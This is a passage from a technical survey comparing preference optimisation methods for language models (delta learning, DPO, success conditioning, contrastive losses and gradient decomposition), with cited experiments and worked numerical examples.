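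Suppose the student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Then $\alpha_0$ is 0.81, $\alpha_c$ is 0.59 and $\alpha_r$ is 0.31, and the useful signal is about 0.10. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student. Supervised training on the better teacher's labels would eventually lower the student's accuracy to 70%.

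The improvement that the theorem guarantees may be small. If the teachers' errors are perpendicular to each other and to the student's, this student can reach at most 80.2% accuracy. Training also has to stop at the right moment, because the student's parameters keep moving along $v$ and eventually point in that direction, where accuracy is 57%, lower than either teacher's. The student does much better if the teachers make the same kind of error to slightly different degrees, because most of the error then cancels in $v$. If the teachers' errors point in exactly the same direction, still perpendicular to the student's, the student's best accuracy is 87%. Models from one family may well share many errors, which would be a reason to take both answers from the same family.

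The proof is also limited as evidence about contrast because it involves only two labels. Pushing the rejected label down is then the same as pushing the chosen one up, as in Feng and Yang's experiment on Quora questions. The rejected label matters here because it removes every input on which the teachers agree. Training only on the better teacher's labels for the remaining inputs would give the same direction of update. In open-ended writing, pushing the rejected response down does more than select examples, and the theorem does not cover that effect.

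### The same starting model, different conclusions

Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, while Geng and colleagues concluded that it hardly matters beyond a certain level. Both groups trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO, which makes their results easier to compare than most. The table shows how scores changed from the starting model, which each group evaluated separately.

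| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues: supervised, best answers | +23.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 | +2.7 |
| Pan and colleagues: DPO, best against worst | +23.8 | +2.7 | +3.1 | +15.4 | +3.6 |
| Geng and colleagues: DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | +23.9 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +10.9 | +7.4 |

The two groups' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers helps little once the gap is large enough. The gaps that Pan and colleagues tested may all have been past that point, although there is no way to convert their reward-model scores to GPT-4o's five-point scale. Both groups also found that training on pairs with mediocre chosen answers can help a lot. Even Pan and colleagues' low-against-worst pairs doubled Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2.

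Geng and colleagues disagree with Pan and colleagues about whether supervised training on strong answers can match DPO. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues found that the two methods nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues average. On the other four benchmarks in the table, DPO gained about twice as much as supervised training in Pan and colleagues' experiments too.

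The strong answers also differed. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, while Geng and colleagues used the 72B model's answers without selecting among them. Picking the best answer gives supervised training better answers to copy, as it did in the SLiC-HF experiments on summaries.

Geng and colleagues suggest that Tülu had little left to gain from imitation because its earlier SFT had already used answers from people and GPT-4o. That cannot explain the disagreement by itself, since both groups started from the same model, but it might in combination with the choice of prompts. Pan and colleagues excluded prompts that Tülu had seen during SFT, whereas Geng and colleagues describe no such filter. A model learns less from a second answer to a prompt if it has already learned from a strong one.

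The disagreement about how much the quality of chosen answers matters is harder to settle. Pan and colleagues found a large benefit from better chosen answers mostly on AlpacaEval 2, and their results on the other benchmarks are closer to a plateau.

Geng and colleagues' settings also made it easier for their models to go beyond the chosen answers. They used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length, with a beta of 5 or 10. For an answer of 700 tokens, roughly the average length of their chosen Qwen answers, that corresponds to an ordinary beta of 0.007 or 0.014. Pan and colleagues used 0.1, and a lower beta lets DPO move a model further beyond its training data. Neither group varied beta enough to show how much the lower value contributed.

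### Reasoning models

*Decomposing the Delta* extended the idea to models that write out long chains of reasoning. Supervised training of an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on answers from a weak 7B model lowered its maths scores, while training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised them. DPO worked about equally well with either source. The weak pairs contrasted unchecked answers from the 7B model with unchecked answers from a 3B model, while the strong pairs contrasted correct DeepSeek-R1 answers with incorrect ones.

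Using stronger models to write the chosen answers barely changed maths scores, but steadily improved scores in science and programming, which were not in the training data. Training the model to prefer wrong solutions to correct ones still raised its maths score slightly, which the hypothesis does not easily explain. The paper's explanation is that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Another possible explanation is that DPO on maths solutions brings a small gain whichever answer is preferred. Training the model to prefer worse reasoning would help to distinguish the two.

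The Allen Institute used delta learning at a larger scale in *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models. For the reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The institute chose this approach because too few open models produced visible reasoning for its earlier method, which collected answers from many models. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter development model.

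| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 |
| Olmo after SFT | 70.3 |
| + more supervised training, on the chosen answers | 64.5 |
| + DPO, on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further supervised training lowered the score on all ten benchmarks, while DPO raised it on seven. This is strong evidence that training on contrasting pairs can still help when supervised training no longer does. However, the answers were not weak, because the model that wrote the chosen ones scored nearly 13 points higher than the student. The experiment therefore does not test whether a model can surpass the chosen answers it trains on.

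The damage from supervised training is also puzzling, because Geng and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model helps. *Olmo 3* conjectures that the new answers were worse than those in the model's earlier SFT data, which came from other strong reasoning models and had been extensively filtered. If so, whether copying the new answers helps depends on how they compare with the earlier training data, and the benchmark score of the model that wrote them is a poor guide.

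DPO also prepared the model better for reinforcement learning. In single runs, the SFT model scored 71.9 after reinforcement learning, while the DPO model rose from 72.7 to 74.1. The report also says that stopping DPO early is important, as expected from the logistic-regression example.

The same preference data do not automatically improve other models. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs at first made Instella-MoE less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks. Its developers fixed the problem by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across these networks. They had set up those mechanisms for much higher learning rates. An ordinary model trained with the same recipe did not have the problem.

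### Differences other than quality

When one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the two sides differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this often spoils the method. Suppose that a feature of style, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's answers and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looked only at that feature, and guessed when it did not separate the answers, could pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

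$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the chosen answer with 75% accuracy, and collecting more data does not reduce that figure. In a dataset with many models, a model that often uses bullet points is sometimes on the chosen side and sometimes on the rejected side, so the feature predicts the choice less well. The formula for DPO's optimum shows the same risk, since it rewards anything more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones, whether or not it makes an answer better.

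Curci and colleagues started with the preference dataset for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which contains answers from many models, ranked by an AI judge. Training on it raised the model's average score over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. When they regenerated the answers using a single pair of models at a time, the average change across the pairs was −0.14 points. The original dataset also improved each of six other models. Answers from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B made three of those models worse, and had little effect on the other three or helped them much less than the original dataset did.

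This contradicts the earlier result with OLMo-2-7B-SFT, where a single pair matched the original data. That experiment trained a larger model and used a different pair of models, so the method may be less reliable than the first experiments suggested. Using more models, with size still the only measure of quality, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested. This supports the explanation based on style, because no judge was involved.

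Safety is another example of an unwanted difference. Geng and colleagues measured how well their models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Training on the Qwen 3B-over-1.5B pairs lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 3B, which wrote the preferred responses, is itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with a score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because training on the Llama 3B-over-1B pairs also lowered Tülu's score, to 82.0, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which all these datasets share, are part of the cause.

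By the same reasoning, DPO should do little to change the values a model expresses if the two answers in each pair reflect much the same values, even if they differ in other ways. The values a model learns also depend on the training method. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) built a synthetic preference dataset in which they could control the values expressed, and found that different preference optimisation algorithms produced different values from the same data.

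## Imitating successes compared with contrasting them with failures

A preference label records which of two answers is better, but in many tasks each answer can be judged separately. For example, a program passes or fails its tests, and a user marks a reply as helpful or unhelpful. Supervised training can then imitate the model's own successful answers, while contrastive training can pair each success with a failure. These labels also allow an exact comparison of the two methods, because one can calculate the success rate of the policy each would reach with unlimited data and a model able to represent any policy.

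Training only on the sampled answers that succeeded has several names, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) calls it success conditioning and works out what it optimises.

### What imitating successes optimises

Let $q(x,y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ succeeds. It can lie between 0 and 1, for example because raters disagree. Let $V(x)$ be the base model's overall success rate on that prompt. By Bayes' rule, the model's successful and failed answers have the distributions

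$$\pi_+(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q(x,y)}{V(x)},\qquad \pi_-(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(1-q(x,y)\big)}{1-V(x)}$$

Supervised training on the successes converges to $\pi_+$. It multiplies each answer's probability by that answer's success rate divided by the average success rate, so an answer that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely.

Imitating successes can achieve very little. Russo gives the example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two actions with fixed success rates, here 0.495 and 0.505. The base policy chooses each action half the time, so it succeeds half the time. After success conditioning, it chooses the better action with probability 0.505, which raises its success rate to 0.50005. That gain of 0.00005 is 1% of what it would gain by always choosing the better action.

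The bandit illustrates a general result. Russo proves that success conditioning solves a trust-region problem, which means that it finds the best policy within a certain distance of the starting one. The distance is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2$$

In most trust-region methods the developer sets the limit. Here it follows from how much the success rates of the model's answers vary. If we treat a whole answer as one action and write $V_+$ for the success rate after training, three quantities are equal:

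$$\frac{V_+-V}{V}=\chi^2(\pi_+\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[q(x,y)\big]}{V^2}$$

Under exact success conditioning, the relative improvement, the distance the policy moves, and the relative variance in success rates are equal. In the bandit example, all three are 0.0001. A variance cannot be negative, so exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When it fails, the policy barely moves. Because the three quantities are equal, a developer could estimate the improvement from how far the model has moved, without labelling any new answers.

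A limit on chi-squared divergence particularly restricts how much the probability of rare answers can increase. Russo shows that under a fixed chi-squared limit, an answer with a small initial probability $p$ can rise to roughly $\sqrt{p}$, while under a limit on the KL divergence that DPO's derivation uses, it can rise to roughly $1/\log(1/p)$. Ignoring constants, a one-in-a-million answer can rise to 0.1% under the chi-squared limit and 7% under the KL limit.

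The guarantee covers exact success conditioning, but a trained model only approximates $\pi_+$. For language models, Russo bounds the resulting change in success rate by $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is how far the model's loss on successful answers exceeds the lowest possible loss. An excess of 0.02 keeps the success rate within 10 percentage points of the exact policy's. The loss is summed over tokens, so for a 200-token answer that is an average excess of only 0.0001 per token.

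The guarantee also depends on the definition of success. Developers often turn graded scores into successes by counting every answer above some threshold. This can speed up improvement by making the success rates differ more, but a very high threshold favours answers that score well by luck. Russo simulated 100 actions, of which one reliably scored about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but often scored close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds picked out the reliable action, but very high ones favoured the erratic actions, and the average score fell below its starting value.

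### Repeated rounds

A developer can sample new answers from the trained model and repeat the process. Russo left open whether this converges to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026) proved in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it does for a broad class of problems. The limit is the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

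For single-step problems, the policy after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,q^k$. Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. However, the constant becomes very large when the two best answers are almost equally good. In the two-armed bandit, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 1.02, so it takes 110 rounds to reach a probability of 90%. For multi-step problems in which later rewards count for less, the bound on the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large.

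These rates are slower than those of standard planning algorithms. Brun and Sun partly defend this by arguing that small changes keep learning stable. Their proofs assume exact updates, but with a finite number of samples, a rare good answer might not appear in a round, leaving the model with no good answer to imitate.

### Two answers with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4

A less evenly matched example makes it easier to compare success conditioning with DPO. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which the base model gives equally often. A succeeds 80% of the time and B 40%, so the base model succeeds 60% of the time. In 100 samples, we would expect 60 successes (40 A and 20 B) and 40 failures (10 A and 30 B).

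Success conditioning copies the 60 successes. It therefore gives A two thirds of the time and succeeds 66.7% of the time.

For DPO, we pair a randomly drawn success with an independently drawn failure. The earlier formula for DPO's optimum requires the chosen and rejected answers to be independent, which holds here by construction. With $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ as their distributions, it becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{q(x,y)}{1-q(x,y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

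The odds that A succeeds are 4 to 1 and the odds that B succeeds are 2 to 3, so A's odds are six times as high. With beta at 1, DPO trains the model to produce A six times as often as B.

| Training | Probability of A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 60.0% |
| Success conditioning, 1 round | 0.67 | 66.7% |
| Success conditioning, 2 rounds | 0.80 | 72.0% |
| Success conditioning, 5 rounds | 0.97 | 78.8% |
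| DPO, beta 5 | 0.59 | 63.5% |
| DPO, beta 1 | 0.86 | 74.3% |
| DPO, beta 0.5 | 0.97 | 78.9% |

At a beta of 1, DPO's whole advantage over one round of success conditioning comes from the failures. If the rejected answers were ordinary samples from the base model, the two methods would have the same optimum, with A twice as likely as B. Using failures as the rejected answers triples that ratio, because A is a third as likely as B to fail.

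Lowering beta raises the factor of 6 to a higher power. Without drawing new samples, DPO with a beta of 0.5 does about as well as five rounds of success conditioning. Above a beta of about 2.6, DPO stays so close to the base model that it does worse than one round of success conditioning, but developers normally use much lower values. In Russo's bandit, DPO with a beta of 0.1 would choose the better action 60% of the time and achieve 20% of the possible gain, while success conditioning achieves 1%.

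### Adding contrast to success conditioning

In practice, developers often add a supervised term to a contrastive loss. Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, asked when such a combination beats success conditioning alone. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\delta-s(y_+)+s(y_-)\big)\Big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)\big]$$

where $y_+$ is a success and $y_-$ an independently drawn failure. The margin $\delta$ and the supervised weight $\lambda$ work as they do in SLiC-HF. The score $s(y)$ is either the answer's log-probability, which SLiC-HF uses, or the log of its ratio to the reference probability, which DPO uses.

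When $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are both large enough, the two versions have the same optimum. If every answer has some chance of success, it is

$$\pi^*=\pi_++\frac{1}{\lambda}\big(\pi_+-\pi_-\big)$$

The combined loss goes to the success-conditioned policy and then a further step away from the failures. This raises the success rate above that of success conditioning by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[q(x,y)\big]}{\lambda\,V(1-V)}$$

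The gain is positive whenever some answers succeed more often than others. Sarangi and Sinha also show that this optimum solves the same trust-region problem as success conditioning, but with a wider limit.

For answers A and B, the gain is about 0.17 divided by $\lambda$. The table gives the success rate at the optimum for several settings, calculated from a formula in one of the paper's proofs. The base model gives both answers equally often, so the two versions of the score lead to the same results. Success conditioning alone reaches a success rate of 66.7%.

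| Margin $\delta$ | No supervised term | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| 1 | 69.2% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 78.1% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

Contrast does harm with a margin of 0.5, and the supervised term limits that harm. Raising the margin to 3 makes contrast helpful, but the supervised term then removes part of the benefit. In this idealised setting, the gain therefore does not come from the supervised term, and the best choice is a large margin without one.

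Sarangi and Sinha found the same in an experiment with real search queries and 32 artificial actions for each. A small neural network did best with the largest margin and no supervised term, whether or not the base policy already favoured the better actions. They prove that the combination can beat success conditioning, but not that it beats contrast alone.

### When contrast does worse

A small margin does harm because the labels are noisy. B sometimes succeeds and A sometimes fails, so some pairs favour the wrong answer. Among pairs that compare A with B, six out of seven favour A. Once A leads by the margin, the pairs that favour A have no further effect, but those that favour B still push A down at full strength. Without a supervised term, the policy settles where A's lead equals the margin. Any margin below $\log(0.8/0.4)$, or about 0.69, leaves the policy worse than success conditioning,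 whatever $\lambda$ is.

The version without a reference model can do worse than the base model. Suppose the base model gives A 90% of the time and succeeds 76% of the time. With a margin of 1 and no supervised term, training lowers A's probability to 73% and the success rate to 69%, because A's lead was already larger than the margin.

With a reference model, the margin measures how much the successful answer's lead over the failed one has grown since training began. Sarangi and Sinha prove that the optimum's success rate is then never below the base model's. The reference model also carries over the base model's preferences, so in single-step problems, training with a reference model does at least as well as training without one if the base model gives better answers more often, and no better if the base model gives worse answers more often.

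DPO replaces the sharp cutoff with a smooth curve and has no margin. Sarangi and Sinha show that when there are two answers and DPO's beta is too high, adding a supervised term cannot lift DPO above success conditioning, but adding a margin can. The supervised loss is flat at its optimum, $\pi_+$, so it does not affect which side of $\pi_+$ the combined optimum falls on.

In problems with several steps, the combined loss can fail at every setting. In a simplified version of Sarangi and Sinha's counterexample, one option succeeds 90% of the time. The other leads to a second choice, where one action always succeeds and one always fails, and the base policy picks the good action only 10% of the time. The first option therefore succeeds far more often in the data, so training favours it. But training also teaches the policy to pick the good action at the second choice, after which the neglected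 option would succeed every time.

Success conditioning still takes that option 10% of the time and succeeds 91% of the time overall. With a margin of 5 and $\lambda$ at 10, the combined loss takes it 2% of the time and succeeds 90.2% of the time overall. The full counterexample adds another starting point, so that success conditioning does better for every margin and every finite $\lambda$.

This problem affects losses that compare individual steps. A loss that compares complete answers, such as ordinary DPO, would treat "the second option, followed by the good action" as one answer that always succeeds, so the single-step results would apply.

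### When a checker is never wrong

When every answer is either right or wrong, as with a program that checks the result of a calculation, every $q$ is 0 or 1 and $\pi_+$ contains only correct answers. Exact success conditioning then reaches a success rate of 100% in one round, even if the base model was right only 1% of the time. Sarangi and Sinha show that the combined loss has the same optimum for any positive $\lambda$. No correct answer appears among the failures, so the contrastive term has no further effect once the wrong answers have lost all their probability. The supervised term then keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the base model.

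Yet in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, DPO with a likelihood term did better than supervised training on problems with checkable answers. That advantage must come from something the exact theory leaves out. Real training uses a limited number of samples, stops before it converges, and has to generalise to unseen problems, and contrast may help with any of these. Sarangi and Sinha acknowledge that their analysis does not settle whether it does.

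### A test on a search engine

Sarangi and Sinha tested their losses on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with real search queries. They used generative retrieval, in which a language model reads a query and writes identifiers that point to passages. The model was BART-large, and each identifier had at most 31 tokens. A separate model with 0.6 billion parameters scored each passage's relevance from 0 to 1, and an identifier's reward was the average score of its passages.

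For each of 10,000 training queries, they collected up to 100 identifiers by beam search. They then drew eight successes and eight failures from this pool, treating the reward as a probability of success. An identifier with a reward of 0.7 could therefore appear among the successes or the failures. They repeated the experiment starting from three stages of the model's earlier training, with three random seeds for each.

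They measured reward in two ways. Expected reward is the average over random samples from the model and corresponds to the success rate in the theory. Beam reward is the average over the 100 identifiers that beam search returns and is closer to what a search engine uses. The table shows some of the results.

| Training | Expected reward, early model | Expected reward, final model | Beam reward, midpoint model |
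|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.530 | 0.631 | 0.438 |
| Supervised, on successes | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.417 |
| DPO | 0.490 | 0.651 | 0.474 |
| DPO plus supervised term | 0.527 | 0.657 | 0.474 |
| Combined loss, no reference model | 0.683 | 0.720 | 0.476 |
| Combined loss, with reference model | 0.684 | 0.723 | 0.486 |

Supervised training had a much higher expected reward than DPO but a lower beam reward, below even that of the untrained model. This is probably because expected reward depends mostly on the few identifiers that the model writes most often, while beam reward gives all 100 on the list equal weight. Supervised training can improve those few and do little for the rest. The combined losses beat both methods on both measures.

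At its exact optimum, DPO cannot do worse than the base model, but in training with the early model it lowered expected reward from 0.530 to 0.490. Likelihood displacement could explain this, since the model can move probability from the successes to identifiers outside the pool. It would also explain why the supervised term helped here even though it only reduced the gain in the idealised example. For both versions of the combined loss, expected reward rose above that of supervised training as the supervised weight increased, and larger margins gave better results.

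It is less certain how much the combined losses improve on DPO with a supervised term. The settings tried for DPO with a supervised term included a beta of 0.01 with a supervised weight of 2, which is almost pure supervised training and should have scored close to 0.647 with the early model. The reported score of 0.527 suggests that Sarangi and Sinha chose the settings using a measure other than expected reward, perhaps beam reward. If so, the table understates the expected reward that DPO with a supervised term can reach.

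Sarangi and Sinha prove that the version without a reference model never puts two answers in the wrong order when success conditioning orders them correctly. In their experiment, this version did best on several measures of ranking, although the version with a reference model had the higher reward.

### From retrieval to chat

These retrieval results are only weak evidence about chat models. The theory requires estimates of how often each answer succeeds. A pool of 100 short identifiers nearly provides them, because the same identifier can appear repeatedly as a success and as a failure. A chat answer of several hundred tokens will probably never occur twice, so it has only one label, which is not enough to tell whether it succeeds 80% or 40% of the time. Fisch and colleagues also showed that pairs that share no answers do not determine which policy DPO converges to.

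A chat model also has far more possible answers outside its training pairs, so displaced probability can shift to many more alternatives. Some of those answers may be good, as in open-ended writing, or they may comply with requests the model should refuse, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. The relevance model that selected the successes also scored the results, which favours a model that has learned the relevance model's biases.

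The role of noise is more likely to carry over. People disagree when they judge open-ended answers, and a good answer sometimes loses. In theory, this is the setting where contrasting successes with failures can add something to imitation. Noise is also a reason to choose margins carefully, because with a small margin the mislabelled pairs keep pushing good answers down after the correctly labelled pairs have stopped pushing them up.

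## Separating the two halves of the gradient during training

Comparing finished models cannot show when in training it helps to lower the probability of rejected answers. In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of each half of the update at successive checkpoints within individual training runs. Their split applies to many losses because, according to *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, preference objectives share the same local update directions and differ only in how they weight them.

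### Endpoint probing

The method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the end of training. The final model answers a set of prompts, and those answers become the target. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the target answers. At an earlier checkpoint with parameters $\theta_t$ and training loss $\mathcal{L}$, the score is

$$\delta_t=\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)$$

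A positive score means that a small training step would make the final answers more likely. For DPO, let $w$ be the weight on each pair, $g_w$ and $g_l$ the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, as before, and $g_{\text{end}}$ the gradient of the average log-probability of the final answers. The score is then the sum of two parts:

$$\delta_t=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w\,g_w]\cdot g_{\text{end}}}_{\text{positive half}}\;\underbrace{-\;\mathbb{E}[w\,g_l]\cdot g_{\text{end}}}_{\text{negative half}}$$

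This is the earlier formula for how a DPO step changes an answer outside the pair, applied to the answers the model eventually gives.

A step with learning rate $\eta$ should reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ by about $\eta\,\delta_t$, with an error that shrinks with the square of $\eta$. To check this, Wang and colleagues took one gradient step on a copy of the model at each checkpoint and measured the actual change in the loss. The predictions matched the measurements with an $R^2$ of about 1 for DPO on Qwen3-1.7B and PPO on Pythia-2.8B. The check used plain gradient steps, but developers normally train with AdamW, an optimiser that adds momentum and rescales the update to each parameter, so a real training step can have a different effect.

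### How the halves trade places in DPO

The main DPO run trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. On prompts like those in the training data, the positive half of the gradient moved the model towards its final answers. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which were related but new, the positive half did so at first but moved the model away from those answers after about step 5,500. The negative half initially moved it away from them, then towards them from around step 3,500. In a shorter run with Qwen3-1.7B, the two halves swapped directions between steps 120 and 150.

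The full update favoured the final answers throughout the Pythia run. The gradients of the two halves stayed roughly the same size, so the reversal came from a change in their directions. With Qwen, the reversal also appeared when Wang and colleagues sampled the final answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

They suggest that the positive half eventually overfits to the chosen answers, while the negative half moves probability to other likely answers through the squeezing effect. But their definition of the target could produce the same reversal without overfitting. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers with separate logits: the model's original favourite, the answer it will eventually prefer (the final answer), a chosen answer with probability 0.05, and a rejected answer with probability 0.15. The last three rows of the table show how fast the final answer's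 log-probability changes per unit of step size, for very small steps.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original favourite | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the final answer | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Effect of raising the chosen answer | +0.375 | −0.225 |
| Effect of lowering the rejected answer | −0.275 | +0.325 |
| Both together | +0.100 | +0.100 |

As in the earlier examples, raising the probability of the chosen answer takes the most probability from whichever answer is most likely, and lowering that of the rejected answer gives the most to it. Early in training, the most likely answer is the original favourite, so the positive half of the gradient helps the final answer catch up. Once the final answer is the most likely, the positive half takes the most probability from it and the negative half gives the most to it. Any method that defines its target by where training ended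 will tend to find that target already likely in the late checkpoints. The example has only one prompt, whereas the experiment measured how training on some prompts affected answers to others, so the example offers only a possible explanation.

The experiment also tested whether DPO gives the most weight to the most useful pairs. The top third of pairs by weight did not consistently contribute most to the final answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weight mainly protects against overfitting by reducing the influence of pairs that the model already separates well.

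In an online version of DPO, Qwen3-1.7B generated both answers in each pair and a reward model ranked them. The reversal between the two halves of the gradient also occurred in this setup, which suggests that stale data alone did not cause it. However, the measurements used a fixed set of 500 pairs drawn from the whole run, so many pairs did not come from the checkpoint being tested.

### Opposition in PPO and GRPO

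In PPO, the positive half of the gradient pushed the model towards the final answers at every checkpoint, and the negative half pushed it away from them. The two nearly cancelled, so the total was close to zero even though neither half was small. The same pattern appeared in three GRPO experiments, on function calling with Gemma4-E4B, simulated customer service with Qwen3.5-9B, and maths with Qwen3-0.6B. The total fluctuated, though in maths it stayed positive.

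Wang and colleagues interpret the negative half as encouraging exploration by stopping the model from settling too quickly on answers that currently score well. The measurements fit this interpretation but do not test it directly. A gradient that opposes the final answers could be preserving useful alternatives or merely slowing training.

Training on fresh samples does not always produce this opposition. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's probabilities. There, the negative half pushed towards the final answers throughout, but the positive half began to push away from them near the end.

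### Changing the balance during training

Half of the update may still improve the model even when it pushes against the model's final answers. Wang and colleagues removed the negative half early in DPO training and, in a separate test, the positive half late in training. Each half was pushing against the final answers on new prompts at the stage when it was removed, yet both removals lowered the win rate.

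They then built a version of DPO, cDPO, that shifts gradually from one half to the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^{+}_{\text{DPO}}+2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^{-}_{\text{DPO}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{+}_{\text{DPO}}$ and $\mathcal{L}^{-}_{\text{DPO}}$ are the parts of the loss that raise chosen answers and lower rejected ones, and $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over a set interval. Setting $\lambda_t = 1/2$ gives ordinary DPO. On AlpacaEval, DPO won against the SFT model 72.14% of the time with Qwen3-1.7B and 67.10% with Llama3-8B. Various cDPO schedules won 83.56% to 87.91% of the time with Qwen and 69.54% to 77.52% with Llama.

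The schedule chosen for Qwen used only the positive half for the first 100 steps. Removing the negative half early in training did harm in one test, but that test compared models before the negative half could be reintroduced, so it may be possible to delay training against rejected answers. The end of the schedule is riskier. With Pythia, two of three schedules lost much of their gain once the negative half dominated, so it matters when training stops.

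The results for the PPO and GRPO versions are less consistent and don't support a single rule for whether to weaken or strengthen the negative half. The best setting for Gemma weakened it by at most 0.1%, and any benefit from so small a change would be hard to tell from chance. The best setting for Qwen3.5-9B strengthened it as more prompts had only successful answers.

The models in these experiments had between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, and the probes covered only a few checkpoints in each run. The final answers are only those the model happened to reach, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be the best ones.

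### Learning from wrong answers alone

A more direct test of the negative half is to train on it alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, sampling eight answers to each problem. One version only raised the probability of correct answers, and the other only lowered the probability of wrong ones.

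The table shows pass@k, the percentage of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 measures ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
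| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, penalising wrong answers gave most of the accuracy gain that PPO and GRPO achieved, without narrowing the range of problems the model could solve. Training on correct answers alone narrowed that range. The differences on AIME 2025 are less reliable because it has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points at pass@256.

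Suppressing errors can work this well because the model already produces right answers some of the time. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If training eliminates the wrong answer and the rest keep their proportions, the right answer rises to 80%. If the right answer had started at 1%, it would rise only to 2%, and training would have to sample and suppress many other wrong answers before the right one became likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was close to the first case, since it could already solve nearly all MATH problems within 256 attempts.

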